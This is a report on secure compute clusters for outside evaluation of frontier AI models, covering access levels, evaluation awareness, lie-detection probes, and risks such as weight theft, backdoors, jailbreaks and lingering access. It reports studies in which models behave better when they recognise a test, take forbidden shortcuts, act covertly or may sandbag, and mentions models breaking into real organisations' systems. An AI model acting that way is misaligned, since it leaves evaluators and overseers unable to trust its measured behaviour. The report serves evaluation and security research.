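# Secure compute clusters for third-party evaluation of frontier AI models

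## What a secure evaluation cluster is and why one is proposed

A secure evaluation cluster is a group of computers on which people from outside an AI company can test one of the company's models without being able to take a copy of it. It is meant for frontier models, the most capable of their time, and particularly for closed ones, which customers can use over the internet but only the developer holds. Government institutes, academics and non-profit groups want to test these models for dangerous abilities and for faults that the developer missed or would rather play down. Evaluators who send test questions through the developer's interface reveal them to the developer, but a developer that hands over the model instead may permanently lose control of it, because models are easy to copy.

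### Models, tests and machines

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of text through it and gradually adjusts the weights until it predicts the text well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its paper on confidential inference (running a model so that outsiders cannot read the data) that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Anyone who has the weights and code to run them can run the model on their own machines and by their own rules.

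When someone types a question, the program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The weights stay the same between questions, but the intermediate results, called activations, change, and researchers study them for signs of what the model is doing internally. After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has a raw score called a logit. The probability of token *i*, with logit *z*ᵢ, is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

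A user of a chat service normally sees only the tokens the program picked. An evaluator who sees the logits can also tell that a harmful continuation had, say, a 9 per cent chance, even when the program produced a harmless one.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an evaluator can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals and find out what the model could do without them. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want such tests for models whose weights anyone can download.

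*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses AI systems or the organisations that operate them. In this report, third-party evaluation means only the testing of a model by an organisation other than its developer. In the simplest case, the evaluator writes a set of prompts, runs them through the model, grades the answers against written criteria and reports how many failed. A fixed set of questions with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. In AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, the prompts are designed to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm, among other things. In more demanding tests, evaluators give the model tools and a long task, or examine its internals. The access they need therefore ranges from black-box (outputs only) to white-box (all internals, including weights).

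A computing cluster is a set of computers on a fast shared network, with software that hands out jobs among them. For AI work the machines that matter carry GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. One machine is often too small. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 of them just to hold the model, before any room for activations.

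### Two secrets in one test

A benchmark measures a model's ability only if the model was not trained on the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and other work in which leaked test items inflated scores, especially in larger models. Neither finding shows that a developer took a private test from an evaluator's queries. The paper also acknowledges that contracts and promises not to log have long kept outside evaluators' test prompts confidential.

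The paper objects that such arrangements rest on trust. The developer receives the questions in plain text, and a log containing them can end up in the next training set by accident. Someone reading the score afterwards can't rule that out. Many of the paper's authors work for Google, and the system it presents is built partly on Google's cloud, so they have a stake in making the problem look pressing, but the point about accidents is still valid.

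Some test questions are themselves sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help with a chemical weapon contains chemistry that its writers would prefer not to spread. Data providers wrote the AILuminate prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and the evaluators in the *Double Blind Evals* experiment used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed. Such prompts lose their special value the first time someone sends them through an ordinary interface.

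The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret because they required a very large investment, contain trade secrets, and could be used to cause harm if stolen. According to Trask and colleagues, many evaluators get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as reading activations, but most of them have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a readable copy of frontier weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret.

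Open-weight models do not pose this difficulty, because evaluators can download them and test them on their own hardware. Developers of closed models cannot release their weights for testing without giving up the protection they want to keep. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove, and the same would be true of a leaked model.

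Encryption protects model weights in storage or in transit, but they must be decrypted before an ordinary model can run. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted, would in principle avoid this, but Anthropic judges it too immature for the scale and speed that large models require. The weights and the test questions therefore have to be in readable form on the same machine during the test, and whoever controls an ordinary machine can read both. A secure evaluation cluster is an attempt to build a computing environment that neither side has to trust without evidence.

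### Four functions

The cluster must hold the model's weights, so that evaluators can bring their work to the model without receiving a copy. Commercial interfaces already keep the weights in place, and they can offer more than questions and answers. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) pointed out that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3 remotely, and that outsiders could in principle analyse a model's inner workings without receiving its weights. But an ordinary interface is not enough for evaluators, because the developer sees every query and decides which operations are available. An evaluator with a new method for reading activations has to wait until the developer adds it.

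The cluster must also run only approved work from approved people. Shared research computers already have rules for this. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers its *Compute Cluster* free to outside safety researchers, with 256 A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100) and a support team. Under CAIS's *New Project Approval Form*, grantees may use it only for pre-approved research on the safety of machine learning, a scheduler ranks the jobs, and a job stops after 48 hours unless staff have arranged a longer run. CAIS provides computing power but not the large companies' closed models. When a cluster holds such a model, approval has to cover the code as well as the person, because a few lines in an innocent-looking test script could copy the model's weights.

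A secure evaluation cluster also has to control what data leaves it. Some developers isolate test machines for their own reasons. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on one developer's models and training platform, describes a separate cluster for tests in which the model writes and runs code. The code runs in sandboxes, closed environments with no outgoing network connection and no route to internal systems. This isolation protects everyone else from the model. A cluster for outside evaluators needs the same isolation, but it must also let them export their results. A table of scores takes kilobytes and the weights take terabytes, so even a crude cap on the volume of outgoing data can let the scores out and keep the weights in. Activations are harder to handle because the files can be large and the evaluator may have good scientific reasons for wanting them.

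The fourth function, which ordinary clusters mostly lack, is to let each side check the other. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and lists safety testing and evaluation results among the things it could cover. Trask and colleagues distinguish two ways the operator of a computer can betray its users. It can read their data, which is a failure of privacy, or it can claim to run one program while running another and send back false results, which is a failure of veracity. For example, a developer that hosts the test on its own machines could secretly substitute a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. The developer, in turn, wants to know that the evaluator's code does what the evaluator said.

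A contract can forbid all this, and an inspector can look for it afterwards. A third option is to use chips that can sign a report of which software they are running, so that both sides can read the report before they send anything in. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype built this way for a model provider and an auditor who do not trust each other.

These functions sometimes conflict. Reviewing code and having a person read every file before it leaves the cluster both take time. An evaluator with two weeks before a model's release may prefer a plain interface today to a well-guarded cluster next month. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency, but holds that secure infrastructure can limit the loss of security.

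### Where the idea comes from

Part of the idea predates the current worry about frontier models. In 2022 the United States was planning a National AI Research Resource, a public scheme to give academics computing power and data. Anderljung and colleagues argued that academics would also need access to models, because companies would increasingly refuse to let others download them. They proposed that the resource host models behind an interface, let researchers spend their computing budgets on models hosted elsewhere, and find ways to persuade developers to take part.

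Their arithmetic shows why machines alone seemed the wrong remedy. Training PaLM, then Google's newest language model, had cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million. A study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each, with answers of the same length. That is 400,000 tokens, or $24 at OpenAI's price of the time. For work of that kind the scarce thing was the model. (Long tasks with tools, or fine-tuning, use far more computing power than short questions do, so the figure is a poor guide to what a serious evaluation costs now.)

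The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2023) extended the argument to Britain, recommending that the UK AI Research Resource offer an interface to frontier models as well as computing power, because this might be the more direct way for academics to scrutinise them. Both national schemes are forms of public compute, which *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) loosely defines as initiatives that use government money to provide for particular groups.

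These early proposals protect only one of the two secrets. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the host to monitor the interface for suspicious activity, such as mass-producing political content. This is sensible for a host worried about misuse, but an evaluator whose test consists of several thousand secret questions about weapons could hardly accept it.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, published by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues in July 2024 and in a journal version in April 2025, placed the problem in a wider research agenda. The paper sorts open problems by capacity and by target. Capacities are things that governance requires people to be able to do, such as gaining access or verifying a claim. Targets are the parts of AI development to which a capacity applies, such as data, computing power and models. The paper treats "provision of compute resources" and "facilitation of third-party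 access to models" as separate problems because they concern access to different targets. The first is how researchers outside the big companies can get machines adequate to their work, and the second is how an outsider can examine a system whose developer has reasons to keep it closed.

The separation is a sensible way to organize research, but in practice an evaluator needs the answers together. With GPU time but no access to a closed model, an evaluator can study only open models. An interface to a closed model lets the evaluator query it, but without their own machines they can't run new code next to the weights. A secure evaluation cluster would provide both computing power and model access. It would also involve verification, because each side must be able to check the other.

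By late 2026 deeper access had become a common demand. The *Singapore Consensus*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows greater scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make it possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for "deep, secure access to non-public information", and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also calls for more access. More than 100 researchers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), held in May on how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about models without unrestricted access to the weights. RUSI, a British think tank, runs the *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, a project sponsored by Google that brings developers, evaluators and security specialists together to write guidance on the risks. There have also been pilots.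 In one, Trask and colleagues tested a closed Gemini model on a single protected GPU without revealing the questions to Google. They call the step to clusters of many machines the "next milestone", and the *Singapore Consensus* describes an "implementation gap" between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. No cluster that lets many outside evaluators test closed frontier models is publicly known, although a company or a government could be running one without announcing it.

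## What evaluators need: access, test data and compute

Designers of a secure evaluation cluster need to know which tests people will want to run on it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Lack of access to the right models often limited the researchers' work, but the kind of access they needed varied greatly by research area. Counting a model's wrong answers requires little more than a way to send it questions, while investigating whether it behaves better in tests than in use may require reading its activations and perhaps changing them.

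### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Jacob Charnock and four colleagues, January 2026) describes three access levels for outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
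|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read answers, including the chain of thought; test checkpoints from earlier in training and a version without safety training; switch the safety filters on and off | System prompt and tools; which sensitive topics the training data contain or leave out; statements about the company's own test results; the safeguards, their design and their measured performance | At least 20 business days |
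| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune on any data; change how the program picks tokens; read log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Settings and tool configurations of the running model; a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations; read gradients and all logits; fine-tune with a custom loss function; examine the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

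The chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The filters are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers.

At AL1 an evaluator can run a benchmark, try to get past the model's refusals, and compare it with the version that never had safety training. That comparison helps to show whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. But an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on how good they are at finding the right ones. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

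AL2 adds log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer with a probability of 1 per cent, an evaluator who sees only the answers has to collect about 2,500 of them to estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. With log-probabilities, one run is enough. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways. AL2's other important addition is fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data.

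At AL3 the evaluator also gets gradients. A gradient shows how much a slight change in each weight or activation would affect some quantity, such as the probability of a harmful answer. Evaluators can use gradients to calculate which change would break the model's safeguards, while a black-box evaluator would have to guess. A custom loss function lets them choose what fine-tuning optimizes for. They can do all of this on site or through an interface on the developer's servers.

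Current practice is mostly far below AL3. Most third-party evaluations today typically have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who get three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. They may also have to accept a company's assurances without evidence. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's, but METR could not check this.

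Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". They have some grounds for this, because developers have at times offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and details of their filters. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they relied on public documents, so private arrangements may have gone further. They match the three levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though they admit the code is open to interpretation.

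### When a model recognises a test

A model's outputs in a test are good evidence about its outputs in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. A model with evaluation awareness can recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that frontier models can distinguish test transcripts from those of ordinary use well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

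In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but the rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added one line to tell it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent). The size of the drop may not be typical, because this was a few days' work on one environment, which peralice picked because it had given the most telling result before.

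Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. What a model thought the test was about seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs in which they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only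 approximately.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives a simple measure for such distortions, the Safety Validity Gap:

SVG = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|

Here S is a safety score, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and c₁ and c₂ are two contexts with the same content, one of which looks more like a test. For the Fable experiment, the gap would be 27 percentage points. The absolute value drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than it looked, which a developer will want to know.

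An evaluator at AL1 can read the chain of thought and count the runs in which the model mentions a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could then "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous capabilities. The recognition may still leave traces in the activations. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that linear probes could separate test-like from deployment-like contexts. A linear probe is a simple detector that multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

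### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published the policy paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* with the research institute AVERI in May 2026. The paper recommends that evaluators assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. Its evidence for unspoken awareness comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being evaluated in 0.8 per cent of cases, while tools that read its activations found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent. With a newer method that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16 per cent of cases where the model had expressed none.

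Apollo also cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3 as evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The experiment measured how often the model took covert actions, in which it does something it should not and hides it. When the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning and let it continue, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

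Steering does something similar without changing the text. In its simplest form, researchers run a set of prompts that look like tests and a matching set that look like real use, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract the real-use average from the test average. The difference is a direction *v* in activation space that roughly represents "this is a test". As the model works on a new task, the program replaces the activations *h* at that layer with *h* − *cv* for every token, where *c* sets the strength. If this works, the model handles the test as it would real use. Anthropic suppressed such directions in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

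Apollo therefore calls for evaluators to get at least the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, fine-tuning access, model versions with fewer safeguards and the relevant tools. If a developer has a steering tool to counter evaluation awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent. It also says they should generally have the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

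I find the third demand the hardest to

 dismiss. If a developer needed steering before it trusted its own results, an outsider without steering has to check those results with weaker tools. The pseudonymous author cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives an example of what outsiders are left with. Anthropic reported that 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, it gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, and nobody outside can work that out from the published figures.

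The rest of the case is weaker than Apollo suggests. Apollo's business is testing models, so it gains from deeper access. The o3 experiment needs only an interface that lets evaluators edit the reasoning and restart the model from there, which is much less than access to activations. Steering can also fail. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* points out that a probe may find a signal that has no influence on what the model does, in which case suppressing it changes nothing. The cleanest success comes from an artificial case. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluations, then reduced the habit by steering the model towards deployment. They knew the right answer because they had trained the behaviour into the model. Nobody knows the right answer for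 a frontier model, and an evaluator would at least have to steer in random directions as well, to check whether any disturbance of the activations would make the model misbehave.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, and whether more queries or a bigger analysis program can make up for the lack of it. In their experiments the auditor is a probe, here a small neural network that receives information from the model under test and produces a verdict. They varied three quantities:

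- access, ℓ: the output alone (ℓ = 0), then the logit or log-probabilities (ℓ = 1), then the activations of one layer after another, from the output end inwards;
- data, *n*: the number of queries or transcripts;
- compute, *p*: the number of parameters the probe has for each level of access.

They trained 64 probes with different random seeds at every combination and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, *n*, *p*). A level curve joins the combinations with equal scores. If a curve passes through both a point with deep access and few queries and a point with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade one combination for the other without changing the score. The scores are lower bounds, since a more skilled auditor might do better with the same resources.

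**Fairness gaps.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, each with its own gap between two groups:

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction and *A* marks the group. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, Δ is 0.15. The probe estimated Δ using 4 to 100 queries. A larger probe reduced the mean absolute error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. If an auditor simply compares the approval rates of two groups, and both rates are near one half, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.5 with two answers per group and 0.1 with fifty.

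In the manipulated-answers test, the developer is asked about input *x* but returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips while the model's confidence stays about the same. The probe must detect the swap in classifiers it has not seen before, drawn from a population of 1,500. Its score is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

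When the auditor saw only the prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, whether the auditor had one query per model or 1,400, and whether the probe had 500 parameters or 100,000. Adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer then raised it by 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing and the first one by 0.05, to a total of roughly 0.69, which is still mediocre. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

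The experiment does not cover an auditor who asks related questions and looks for contradictions, because the probe judges each response separately. The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers let the developer pick the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching the confidence, the logit alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

The last task, on lies, used four real language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which the model is asked whether a statement is true and is sometimes instructed to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the mean AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

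| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Also log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| Also one hidden layer, near the output | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Almost all the benefit of white-box access comes from a single hidden layer. On average, probes with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layer score slightly lower than probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Mistral is the exception. On that model, a probe with access to one hidden layer and 180 transcripts scored 0.884, and a probe with only log-probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.883. If the developer refused access to activations, an auditor could therefore get nearly the same result with about 17 times as many transcripts. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with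 log-probabilities also gave 0.884, but 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.983, so the extra transcripts would not make up for the missing activations.

Compute can also substitute for access, but only slightly. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe with 2,000 parameters and one hidden layer scored 0.976 on average. Increasing the parameters to 30,000 raised the score to 0.981, as did adding a second hidden layer instead.

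Charnock and colleagues wrote that the different aspects of access (model access, information and time) do not appear to be substitutes for one another. Goyal and colleagues did not compare those three, but their lie detection results suggest that any such rule will have exceptions that depend on the model. Lie detection from the reply text alone scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a regulator who set the required access after testing only Gemma would require too little for Mistral.

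High scores on familiar lies are also a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. The researchers tested the trained probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from someone who has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under such pressure picked a wrong multiple-choice answer, the probes were no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), and had done slightly better with log-probabilities alone. More training data lowered the average score of probes that used hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028. The likely reason is that these probes learned features of one kind of lie, possibly including traces of the instruction to deceive. The poor performance on unfamiliar lies is discouraging, and it is the paper's most important result for evaluators worried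 about a model that deceives on its own initiative.

"Compute" in these experiments means the size of the probe, not the GPU time for running the model, so the finding that compute helps little with lie detection is not a reason to give evaluators fewer machines. The experiments did not cover frontier models, gradients, fine-tuning or steering. They also used data in which the lies were already labelled. An evaluator of a new model would first have to produce these labels by establishing, under neutral conditions, what the model answers when it has no reason to lie.

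### What three tests would require of a cluster

Nobody has published a standard specification for such a cluster, but these findings and some arithmetic give a rough one. For the trillion-weight model discussed earlier, storing the weights alone fills the memory of 25 H100 GPUs.

**A private question set** needs AL1 access, plus log-probabilities if the answers are short. The model version must stay fixed, the evaluator must be able to turn filters on and off, and the questions must not end up in any log the developer can read. The computing needs are moderate. Generating 20 answers of 5,000 tokens each to 2,000 questions produces 200 million tokens, which takes about 11 hours at 5,000 tokens a second. Only a table of scores has to leave the cluster.

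Tests in which the model uses tools are harder to host. Infobae reports that OpenAI found its stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses and synthetic data, and a lack of internet access could also reveal to a model that it is being tested. The cluster therefore needs convincing copies of the websites and services the model would expect to find, and someone has to keep them up to date because newer models may detect a simulation that earlier ones did not.

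**A fine-tuning test for hidden capabilities** needs a private copy of the weights that the evaluator can change and an untouched copy for comparison. AL2 is enough if the evaluator supplies data to a standard training program, but a custom loss function requires AL3. Memory becomes the main constraint. Training all the weights with Adam, a common training algorithm, typically takes about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and running averages, or 16 terabytes in total. Holding that much takes 200 H100s, again without room for activations. Methods that freeze the original weights and train a small number of additional ones need far less memory, though they may bring out less of what the model can do.

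One failed attempt at fine-tuning proves little, because better data or different settings might have worked. The evaluator needs enough time and GPU hours for several attempts, which is a good reason to treat 20 business days as a minimum. The developer must allow training data that its commercial service would reject. The cluster must keep the altered model inside and delete it afterwards.

**A probe on activations** needs AL3 access, meaning software that can copy the activations of any chosen layer for every token and, for steering, write changed values back while the model is running. The software developers use to serve customers quickly often cannot do this. The evaluator also needs labelled examples of several kinds of lie or test awareness, including some not used to train the probe, because Goyal and colleagues found that probes transfer poorly.

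Storage depends on how many layers the evaluator wants. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per token. For 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens, at two bytes per activation, one layer takes 49 gigabytes and all 80 take 3.9 terabytes. One layer near the output was nearly enough to detect familiar lies, but the layer nearest the input helped to expose swapped answers, so the evaluator should be able to choose the layers and change them during the test. GPU time is a minor concern at this scale. Goyal and colleagues needed 2.4 GPU-hours to run about 20,800 short transcripts through their four models, and another 458 to train more than 70,000 probes on single GPUs, some several years old.

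## What can go wrong: theft, leaks, lingering access and models that get out

The altered model from a fine-tuning test and the files from a study of activations would both be valuable to a thief. The most detailed public account of what developers fear when they give outsiders access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the taskforce that RUSI runs with Google's support. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations, which together involved 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and the security industry.

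The report, published in May 2026, covers only closed models and private evaluators, and only harm that people cause, whether on purpose or by mistake. It mentions misbehaviour by the model itself but does not examine it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations.

### Seven risks that people create

Model theft means obtaining a working copy of the model. A thief can take the weights or distil the model, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. Distillation works through an ordinary interface, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models this way. In capability reconstruction, the thief takes know-how, such as training methods and data pipelines, and uses it to build a similar model.

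Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model. An intruder might plant a backdoor or remove the safety controls, and everyone who used the model afterwards would get the altered version. A jailbreak, or safety bypass, works through the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. The attacker words a prompt so that the model ignores its safety training, or hides instructions in a document the model will read.

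Accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence are familiar from ordinary IT. Someone leaves a file in a public folder, a thief gets an evaluator's password, or an intruder finds an account left open after the project ended. Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the seven risks.

Hurel and colleagues give a real example for each threat, but few have much to do with evaluation. The stolen credentials belonged to a sales chatbot. WormGPT, the example of manipulation, is a criminal tool whose maker started from an open model, so nobody had to break in. The example of access persistence is a contractor's folder that anyone could open, which is a case of accidental exposure. They acknowledge that their examples are not necessarily specific to evaluation and that some threats are hypothetical. They give no example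 of an evaluator stealing a closed frontier model.

The closest case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave, weights included, to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites the leak to support its remark that one or perhaps two of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly.

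Hurel and colleagues class the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors, compounded by poor protection. But Meta sent out the files on purpose, and then depended on the care and honesty of every recipient. If 100 people receive a model and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Stricter vetting would lower each person's chance of leaking the model, but a cluster removes the main problem because nobody receives the files.

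### Which access carries which risk

The taskforce rated eight kinds of access against the seven risks and weaponisation. In the table, H, M and L mean high, medium and low, and a dash means the taskforce saw no relevant connection.

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
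| Prompts and answers | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Internals, read | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Internals, write | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

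"High" means the attack would be much harder without this kind of access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings are expert judgement, informed by published research and known incidents, and the authors call them "merely indicative". They do not measure how often attacks happen or how likely a given evaluator is to misuse the access. A developer can use the table as a checklist but can't add up a row to get a total risk.

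Write access to the internals has the most high ratings, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind. Someone who can change weights or activations can alter the model's behaviour directly, and a well-hidden backdoor could survive long after the evaluator has left. In a cluster, the risk depends on which copy the evaluator changes. If it is a private copy that the host deletes after the test, the backdoor never reaches a customer. That copy could still be stolen or leaked, which would be worse than losing the original if the evaluator had removed the copy's refusals.

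Infrastructure access is the only kind with a rating in every column of the matrix, which describes it, without explanation, as "hardest to detect and revoke". A likely reason is familiar to system administrators. A person who controls the machines can create new accounts, edit the logs that would reveal them, and install a program that lets them back in later. Closing the original account then does little to keep that person out, and the host may have to rebuild the system from scratch to be sure they no longer have access.

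The medium rating for theft through infrastructure looks too low for a cluster. It is based on side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from traces such as timing or power consumption, but an administrator of an ordinary machine can simply read the weights from memory. The high rating for theft through read access also needs qualifying, because the taskforce put reading activations and reading weights in the same row, and a cluster should keep them separate.

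Prompts and answers get a high rating for safety bypass. Finding a bypass is often the evaluator's job, so the finding needs protection, because other people could use it until the developer fixes the fault.

### Controls and their price

Hurel and colleagues assign technical, procedural and contractual controls to each risk. The table gives the main ones.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures and contracts |
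|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves for the weights; an environment that allows no exports; watermarks in outputs | Staff screening; session logs; duty to destroy data afterwards |
| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to what the test needs; separate compartments | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns |
| Safety bypass | Fine-tuning only in a sandbox | Time-limited access; agreed rules for disclosure |
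| Accidental exposure | Enclaves; tools that detect leaking data | Security training; duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys | Monitoring for unusual activity; a security check of the evaluator beforehand |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Termination checklists; searches for dormant accounts |
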